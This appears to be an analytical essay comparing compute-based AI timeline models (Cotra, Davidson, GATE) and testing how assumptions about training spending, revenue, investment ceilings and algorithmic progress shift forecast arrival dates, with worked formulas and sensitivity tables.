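Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP is 0.25% of GWP, or roughly $300 billion a year at present. Davidson's ceiling for one run depends on how much the world can spend on FLOP. His model limits that spending to 10% of GWP, which gives a ceiling of 1%, or $1.2 trillion. An earlier draft used 30%, which gives 3%, or $3.6 trillion. The choice between the two matters less than the dollar amounts suggest, because if the cost of a run grows 22% a year and the economy grows 3%, the cost rises from the lower ceiling to the higher one in about six years.

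GATE's only built-in spending ceiling is that consumption and investment together cannot exceed output. Users can also cap the size of the largest training run to represent regulation. This cap does not correspond to a fixed share of GWP, because it limits FLOP and the price of FLOP keeps falling.

The two models with ceilings also differ in how abruptly growth slows. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that effective compute in Cotra's model grows at 84% before spending reaches the ceiling and 59% afterwards. In Davidson's model, the larger slowdown comes well before the ceiling, when the training run has taken its maximum share of the world's chips and growth in the run's cost drops from 97% to 22%.

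### What would happen if revenue fell short

Cotra fixed the spending path in her model in advance, so nothing in the model would change if AI companies earned only half of what they expected next year.

In Davidson's model, the wake-up depends only on what AI can do, so disappointing sales would not delay it. Afterwards, spending rises with world output, so poor AI earnings would matter only to the extent that they reflected slower growth in the whole economy.

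GATE has no prices, so its planner invests to increase future output rather than revenue. One bad year would therefore affect investment only if it changed the planner's expectations. In the default run the planner has no uncertainty, and when uncertainty is added, it learns only from larger training runs, not from sales.

The AI Futures Project's projections of how many chips its modeled company has would also stay the same if revenue were lower, although the dates in its August 2026 update would be later.

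None of the four models directly reduces next year's spending when this year's revenue falls short, though real companies would probably spend less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls current investment a bet on uncertain returns and warns that companies may cut it sharply if the revenue does not come. Training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly.

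The models leave this link out partly because it is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which AI's output pays for more data, compute and researchers. It suggests that AI companies' revenue could serve as a measure of that output, but revenue probably captures only a small share of the value AI creates. The companies' budgets are another possible measure, but most of that money comes from outside investors. GATE's loop therefore draws on much more money than any AI company has, while a loop based on revenue alone would miss most of what companies have spent so far.

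### When revenue can pay for growth

A small model shows how revenue and outside money work together. Let s be the share of revenue that a company spends on computing the following year:

**next year's spending = s × this year's revenue + outside capital**

Here s is 70%, roughly the share of Anthropic's 2025 expenses that went on computing. The company starts with $10 billion each of spending and revenue, and wants to double its spending every year. The last three columns show how much outside capital it needs each year if its revenue grows by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3.

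| Year | Spending | Revenue × 1.5 | Revenue × 2 | Revenue × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | $13bn | $13bn | $13bn |
| 2 | $40bn | $30bn | $26bn | $19bn |
| 3 | $80bn | $64bn | $52bn | $17bn |
| 4 | $160bn | $136bn | $104bn | none |

If revenue and spending both double every year, revenue always covers 35% of the next year's spending and investors have to supply the other 65%. The amount they contribute must therefore double every year too, despite the rapid revenue growth. If revenue grows more slowly than spending, outside capital has to grow faster than spending for a while and ends up funding almost all of it. The need for outside capital peaks and then disappears only if revenue grows faster than spending. In this example, it disappears after three years.

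Without outside capital, spending can grow by a factor of G only if revenue is at least G / s times spending. Doubling every year requires $2.86 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing.

If investors contribute $13 billion every year without ever increasing the amount, and revenue always equals spending, the company's spending rises to $20 billion, then $27 billion, then $32 billion, and levels off near $43 billion. At that level, the company's own $30 billion and the investors' $13 billion are just enough to pay for another year of the same spending. This spending ceiling has nothing to do with GDP, and it could stop a company's spending from growing long before it reaches any limit in Cotra's or Davidson's model.

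In Dean's projections, how much the leading company must raise from investors depends heavily on when it pays for computing. The company has revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, and it spends $100 billion on computing in 2027. If it had to pay for that computing out of 2026 revenue, 70% of that revenue would cover $31.5 billion, and investors would have to supply nearly $70 billion. If it could pay for computing as it used it, 70% of 2027 revenue would cover $98 billion, and it would need almost nothing from investors. A developer that rents chips is close to the second case, but the cloud company that buys the chips then has to cover the gap. A forecast based only on the developer's accounts will therefore make growth seem easier to finance than it is.

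### Reading expectations from investment

The four models use assumptions about AI to project a path for spending or computing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead start from what the largest technology companies are spending and ask how much more productive AI must become for that spending to make sense. Their study is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

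Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. A company in the AI sector keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. They put depreciation at 25% a year and the required return at 15%, so every dollar of capital has to bring in at least 40 cents a year. In their equations, the amount of capital that meets this condition rises in proportion to productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as much capital. The required return, which nobody knows, cancels out of this comparison.

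The data are the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year in which companies only replaced what wore out. At 25% depreciation, $155 billion of replacement implies a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies invest $2,452 billion in total. If productivity rises by a factor of B before 2024 and companies adjust at once, then

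**total investment = 620 × [(B − 1) + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × B]**

in billions of dollars. The first term expands the stock, the second replaces old equipment in the first year, and the third replaces equipment from the larger stock over the next three years. Setting the total to 2,452 gives B = 2.69. On this reading, companies are investing as if AI had made the sector about 2.7 times as productive.

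To estimate GDP from this, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | Gain in GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441bn a year |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186bn a year |
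| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192bn a year |

Investment falls in the first row, something Cotra's and Davidson's spending paths rule out. Once companies have built the capital they want, they only have to maintain it, and investment drops to well under half of its 2027 level. A forecaster who extrapolated from the years of expansion would not predict this drop.

The factor of 2.7 is uncertain because it assumes that companies did most of their building in 2024. Most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027, so the assets it buys have less time to depreciate. Adding up the investment year by year, with 25% depreciation, gives a stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original stock. This would require a correspondingly larger jump in productivity. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the timing makes their estimate too low.

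Expectations, by contrast, lower the productivity gain needed to explain the spending. In the model, a 50% chance of another jump next year makes companies want 78% more capital, even though AI has not improved. If investors already had that expectation between 2024 and 2027, a productivity gain of only about 1.5 would explain the same spending. The investment data cannot separate what AI has achieved from what companies hope it will achieve soon, which is a serious limitation for forecasting.

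Companies may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the present expansion with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when firms built far more than customers turned out to need. Or each company may be building for a market that only one of them can win, in which case their combined investment is larger than any shared view of the future could justify. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The implied jump is still large, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the result doesn't come from adding the companies together. But most of the objection remains, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will invest heavily even if AI makes nobody more productive, and this method would attribute that investment to higher productivity. Conversely, cautious managers, or a firm protecting a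 monopoly, might invest less than AI's productivity would justify.

A 2.7-fold increase adds about $1,050 billion of capital, which has to bring in $420 billion a year at 40 cents per dollar of capital. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a revenue run rate of about $105 billion in August 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the five companies also earn money from AI through advertising, their own products and other cloud customers. But this rough comparison suggests that AI income probably has to grow several times over for the investment to pay off.

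In both Wachter and Wachter's model and GATE, investment responds sensibly to expected returns, yet their results are far apart. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Wachter and Wachter infer from actual investment a gain of about 5% over seven years if no further jump arrives, or 58% if two do. Investors seem to be preparing for much less growth than GATE's planner is assumed to foresee, but neither calculation shows whether investors are right.

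GATE does make one backward inference of this kind, from spending to automation. According to the *GATE* paper, spending on computing had reached about 0.1% of GWP by the 2000s, and the model's equations imply that an economy spending that share has automated about 10% of its tasks. The paper bases the planner's starting level of automation on this result and a separate estimate from labour-market research.

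### 2026 capital spending and the ceiling on one run

The five companies' capital expenditure for 2026 is $755 billion, which is 2.4% of US GDP and 0.6% of GWP, if GWP is about $120 trillion. Wachter and Wachter put peak spending in the telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of US GDP.

These percentages are approximate. The companies report worldwide spending, so dividing by US GDP overstates the share of the American economy involved. Their totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Microsoft counts some leased equipment that others leave out, and its 2026 figure comes from analysts. The total also omits about $38 billion that xAI and four smaller data-centre companies spent in 2025. Correcting for all this would bring 2.4% down to 1% only if well over half of the money had nothing to do with AI.

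Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, about $315 billion in 2026, applies to a single training run, so companies have not exceeded it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing for a current frontier run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Even a $10 billion run would cost about a thirtieth of the ceiling.

The five companies' spending does limit what one run could cost. Continuing the year-by-year addition gives them a combined capital stock of about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026. At 40 cents per dollar of capital, using all of it for a year costs around $570 billion, excluding electricity and staff. If one run used a tenth of this capital, the largest share Davidson considers realistic, it would cost $57 billion, or 0.18% of US GDP, which is far below Cotra's ceiling. To reach that ceiling with the same share,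 the stock would have to grow to nearly $8 trillion, five and a half times its size at the end of 2026.

The spending weakens one reason for choosing 1%. Cotra based the figure on two government projects, and private companies now put a larger share of GDP into AI infrastructure each year than either project used, so money on that scale is evidently available. But investors get data centres in return, which can serve paying customers if a training run disappoints. A $315 billion run would leave its developer with one model and no such fallback.

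Davidson caps the world's spending on FLOP at 10% of GWP, about sixteen times what the five companies are investing in 2026. GATE has no cap, but its users can only set initial investment in AI computing between $50 billion and $800 billion a year, with a default of $200 billion. The five companies' capital expenditure was close to that default in 2024 and is near the top of the range in 2026.

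## How far the forecast dates move when spending assumptions change

A tenfold change in the money available for a training run usually moves the date in a compute-based forecast by a few years at most, and sometimes not at all. The effect depends mainly on whether spending has reached its ceiling by that date.

### A formula for the arrival date

Let R be the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) by which effective compute has to grow. Spending grows by s OOMs a year, FLOP per dollar by h and algorithmic efficiency by a. If the system arrives before spending reaches its ceiling, it takes

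**t = R / (s + h + a)**

years. At the ceiling, spending growth falls to e, the growth rate of the economy. If that happens after T years, effective compute has by then grown by T × (s + h + a) OOMs, and the slower rate applies to the rest:

**t = T + (R − T × (s + h + a)) / (e + h + a)**

T depends on K, the number of OOMs between the starting level and the ceiling in the first year. Spending closes this gap at a rate of s − e, so T = K / (s − e). Substituting this simplifies the second formula to

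**t = (R − K) / (e + h + a)**

The result no longer depends on the growth rate of spending. It doesn't depend on the starting level either, because a tenfold higher start lowers both R and K by one.

A developer needs both enough growth and enough room under the ceiling, so the arrival date is the later of R / (s + h + a) and (R − K) / (e + h + a). Changing an input that affects only the earlier date doesn't move the forecast unless the change is large enough to make that date the later one.

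### The biological-anchors case

In Cotra's model, spending doubles every 2.5 years and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. If the computation required also halves every 2.5 years, which is within her range for algorithms, effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year, with 0.12 from each factor. After spending reaches the ceiling in 2047, effective compute grows by 0.25 OOMs a year. The table shows how many years each of three changes would save on its own.

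| Growth needed from 2025 | Arrival | Spending doubles every 1.25 years | Start of $10bn | Ceiling of 10% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs | 2038 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 6 OOMs | 2041 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 8 OOMs | 2047 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 OOMs | 2055 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 12 OOMs | 2062 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |

For a system that needs 5 OOMs, halving the doubling time of spending cuts the wait from 13.8 years to 10.4. This is almost the largest possible saving, because the faster path reaches the spending ceiling just after the system arrives. A system that needs more OOMs would arrive after that point, so the change would save less time.

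Raising starting spending tenfold removes one order of magnitude (OOM) from the growth required. At 0.36 OOMs per year, the system arrives 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 years earlier, as long as it still arrives before spending reaches the ceiling. Spending also reaches the ceiling earlier, in late 2037 instead of 2047.

Raising the spending ceiling tenfold does not change the date for systems that would arrive before 2047 under the lower ceiling. It brings later systems forward by at most 3.9 years (1 / 0.25 ≈ 3.9), and only systems with requirements so high that they arrive after about 2056 even with the higher ceiling gain the full amount. Near dates therefore depend on the starting level and growth rate of spending, not on the ceiling.

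In the row for 8 OOMs, none of the three changes makes any difference. That system arrives almost exactly when spending reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling cancels the effect of faster growth, and without faster growth, spending doesn't rise enough by then to make use of a higher ceiling. If spending doubled every 1.25 years and the ceiling were also ten times higher, the system would arrive four years earlier. A sensitivity test that changes one input at a time would not show this combined effect.

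Cotra's median date of 2050 is close to that point, corresponding to growth of about 8.7 OOMs at these rates. Faster spending growth or a higher starting level of spending would not change the date. A ceiling ten times as high would bring it forward by only ten months, as would Davidson's ceiling, which is four times as high as Cotra's.

Lowering the spending assumptions moves the date much more than raising them does. If spending doubled only every five years, the date would move to 2054. A tenfold lower start would delay it by about two years, and a tenfold lower ceiling by four. This asymmetry helps explain why the superforecasters' low spending figures had such a large effect when Hadshar put them into Cotra's model.

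### Faster algorithms

The next table repeats the test with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives for recent progress. Effective compute then grows by 0.72 OOMs a year until spending reaches its ceiling, and algorithms contribute two thirds of that growth instead of one third.

| Growth needed from 2025 | Arrival | Spending doubles every 1.25 years | Start of $10bn |
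|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs | 2032 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 OOMs | 2036 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 OOMs | 2038 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 OOMs | 2041 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A higher ceiling doesn't change the arrival date in any of these rows, because all the systems arrive before 2047. Even for much more demanding systems, a tenfold higher ceiling would bring the date forward by at most 1.6 years, compared with the earlier figure of 3.9 years.

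Money matters less here because each OOM takes less time. When effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year, a tenfold larger budget replaces almost three years of progress. When it grows by 0.72, the same budget replaces less than a year and a half. (The more demanding systems do gain something from faster spending growth in this table, but only because they now arrive before the ceiling.)

These results assume that spending doubles every 2.5 years from 2025. The cost of frontier training runs has been rising 2x to 3x a year. At 2.5x a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP in 2031. The ceiling may therefore affect forecasts for earlier dates than the biological-anchors tables suggest. Forecasts for the 2030s would then depend more on whether a single run could exceed the ceiling than on how fast spending reached it.

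### When automation speeds up growth

The formula assumes constant growth rates, but in Davidson's model and *GATE*, growth accelerates as AI takes over more work, because automation raises the output that pays for computing.

A hypothetical case shows how AI automation affects the value of extra spending. Suppose a system needs 8 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year for the first 4 OOMs, before AI has automated anything important. After that, the growth rate rises by 0.3 OOMs a year for every OOM gained. The system arrives after 16 years, instead of 22 years at constant growth.

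If faster spending adds 0.12 OOMs a year, it saves 2.8 years over the first 4 OOMs, with or without feedback. Over the last 4 OOMs, it saves another 2.8 years without feedback but only 0.7 with it, because by then most of the growth comes from automation. A tenfold higher start still saves the full 2.8 years because it removes an OOM from the slow stretch. In such models, early spending therefore saves as much time as the formula predicts, while faster spending growth during the takeoff saves much less.

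Extra chips can themselves speed up automation, an opposing effect that the example leaves out. A ceiling defined as a share of GDP also rises faster if AI speeds up economic growth. But at the ceiling in Cotra's model, raising economic growth from 3% to 10% a year would increase the growth of effective compute only from 0.25 to 0.28 OOMs a year.

John Crox ran a comparable test on Davidson's model in 2025, using the public version with faster progress in computing and algorithms. In his central scenario, the share of world output spent on computing chips grows by 19% a year after the wake-up. Raising that to 40% shortened takeoff by about four months. In the simpler calculation without automation, raising the growth of worldwide spending from 22% to 40% shortened takeoff by 14 months. The two results have different baselines, so the comparison isn't exact, but a smaller effect is expected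 in the model with automation if automation drives most of the progress late in a takeoff. Crox also sped up the growth of the largest run's share of world computing after the wake-up, which hardly affected the date.

### Spending in GATE

Users cannot set a growth rate for spending in GATE, but its adjustment-cost formula gives a rough idea of how much a smaller budget would delay automation.

With GATE's median parameters, full automation arrives in 2034, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. If these parameters match the default settings, the largest run has to grow by 8.3 OOMs in about nine years, after allowing for longer running time, an average of 0.92 OOMs a year.

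If the planner spends $25 trillion on hardware in the first year, it buys new hardware equal to 545% of the existing stock, and the stock grows 6.1-fold after depreciation. If it spends $2.5 trillion, it buys 284%, and the stock grows 3.5-fold. Cutting the budget to one tenth leaves the stock a quarter of an OOM smaller, a delay of about three months at the average pace.

If the hardware budget stayed at one tenth of the original every year, the shortfall would grow but could not exceed one OOM, as long as chip prices and the original budget's growth stayed the same. This limits the delay to about 13 months. Cutting the budget by a factor of 125, the ratio of the planner's initial investment to actual 2024 spending, would create a shortfall of at most 2.1 OOMs and a delay of at most 2.3 years.

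These limits are probably too low for a real run of the model, because a smaller budget would delay automation, which would reduce output and leave less money for later investment and research. The calculation also uses an average pace, although growth in GATE changes a great deal over the period. Epoch AI recommends using the model for its qualitative dynamics and calls its quantitative predictions much less reliable, so a difference of a few months means little. Still, the calculation shows that very different assumptions about investment in GATE need not produce very different dates.

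### Davidson's model with recent data

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 when he created it. With recent data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have both progressed faster than expected. Davidson himself gets a date close to 2040, 2039, if longer running time can replace some training.

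Crox's rerun falls within that range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. But he both raised the growth rates of compute and algorithms and lowered the amount of computation AGI requires.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
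| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

His headline date of 2030 comes from scenarios with dates ranging from 2026 to 2035. Some of these scenarios also include a slowdown in progress.

Assuming faster growth moves the forecast about five years earlier if applied first, and about three years earlier if applied after lowering the estimate of what AGI requires. Lowering that estimate moves the forecast six to eight years earlier. Recent growth data alone therefore gives a date in the mid-2030s, which is later than the range in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. To reach the late 2020s, a forecaster also has to accept the lower estimate of what AGI requires.

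That estimate is much less solid than the growth data. Crox judged that the best AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He combined this with the systems' effective compute and Davidson's guess that 6 OOMs separate 1% from 100% automation, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Using 1% instead of 2.5% would raise the requirement only to about 5 × 10³². The size of the OOM gap matters more. In Crox's conservative scenario, which uses 1% and a gap of 8 OOMs, the requirement rises to 10³⁵.

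### How much of the shift comes from spending

In Crox's version, effective compute grows about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x in the original. Spending on the largest run grows about 3.1x a year instead of 1.9x, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x instead of 1.2x. Measured in orders of magnitude, the faster algorithmic progress adds nearly twice as much to the growth rate as the faster spending growth does. Faster hardware progress accounts for most of the remaining increase.

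The effect of spending on the date is probably smaller than this suggests. Crox left the growth of worldwide chip spending unchanged before the wake-up and sped up only the growth of the largest run's share. Even at the original settings, that share reaches its limit of 10% in about 2029, so for an arrival in 2034 it would be 10% on either path. Faster spending growth can therefore bring the date forward only indirectly, by making early AI systems more capable and starting the feedback sooner. Most of the five years must come from algorithms and hardware. Crox published no run that changes spending alone, so the exact split is unknown.

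The arrival-date formula separates the effects of spending and algorithmic efficiency more clearly for Cotra's model. The table starts from her 2050 median and assumes that, from 2025 onwards, spending grows 2.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x a year, as they have recently.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Faster spending only | 2050 |
| Faster algorithms only | 2037 |
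| Both | 2035 |

Faster spending growth alone does not move the forecast date, because spending reaches its ceiling in 2031 and further progress then depends on hardware and algorithms. If algorithms also improve faster, the higher spending brings the date forward by almost two years. Spending therefore accounts for between none and an eighth of the total shift, depending on the order in which the changes are made.

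*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present expectations. If the threefold rate also replaces hers for 2020 to 2025, the date in the table moves from 2037 to late 2034. That is much earlier than 2050 but still several years after 2030, the date the retrospective treats as the current view.

Any division between spending and algorithms also depends on estimates of algorithmic progress, which can be biased. Researchers make these estimates by comparing models from different years, after adjusting for how much computation each one used. If the companies with the largest budgets also tend to have the best algorithms, researchers will attribute to computation some of the gains that came from algorithms. If smaller developers have the better algorithms, the error goes the other way.

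### Spending compared with other inputs

The table below ranks the inputs by varying each one around a base case with recent growth rates. In the base case, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost grows 2.5x a year until it reaches 1% of US GDP. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. The system needs 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 2025 run, so it arrives in early 2034.

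| Input | Range | Arrival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute required | 4 to 12 OOMs above 2025 | 2029 to 2040 | 11.7 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 5x to 1.5x a year | 2031 to 2043 | 11.4 years |
| Spending ceiling | 10% to 0.1% of US GDP | 2033 to 2035 | 2.8 years |
| Halving time of computation prices | 1.5 to 4 years | 2033 to 2034 | 1.8 years |
| Growth of spending | 4x to 1.5x a year | 2034 to 2035 | 1.1 years |
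| Starting level | $10bn to $100m | 2034 | none |

The ranking depends on the ranges, which are illustrative. The range for the compute requirement spans 8 OOMs, as wide as the range that users can choose from in GATE. Narrowing it to a factor of ten either way would reduce the difference in forecast dates to 3.3 years, not much more than the ceiling produces. Once spending has reached the ceiling, raising the ceiling tenfold has the same effect as lowering the requirement tenfold, provided the higher ceiling still binds. The requirement ranks higher because forecasters disagree about it by many OOMs, whereas few would put the ceiling more than one OOM away from Cotra's. Davidson also ranks the requirement first for its effect on the length of takeoff.

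*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* seems to disagree, arguing that Cotra's choice of anchors matters little because her highest and lowest anchors cancel out and removing them barely changes the result. This defends her median well, but the requirement still matters, because a forecaster who believed only the highest anchor would get a very different date from one who believed only the lowest. In Crox's rerun, lowering the requirement by 3.7 OOMs moved the date by eight years.

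In the table, algorithmic progress moves the date almost as much as the requirement does, although Cotra spent less time on it than on any other main input. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no system can yet do. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged from 2025 onwards, the formula would put her median at about 2043 instead of 2050. None of the single spending changes tested earlier brings the 2050 median forward by even one year.

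Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's forecast was too confident because she entered hardware and algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input, and the table supports this. For spending, letting growth and the ceiling vary together would be just as important. If spending grows 1.5x a year with a ceiling of 0.1% of US GDP, the system arrives in late 2035, no later than with the low ceiling alone. If it grows 4x a year with a ceiling of 10%, the system arrives in the second half of 2032, about six months earlier than with the high ceiling alone and more than a year and a half earlier than in the original case.
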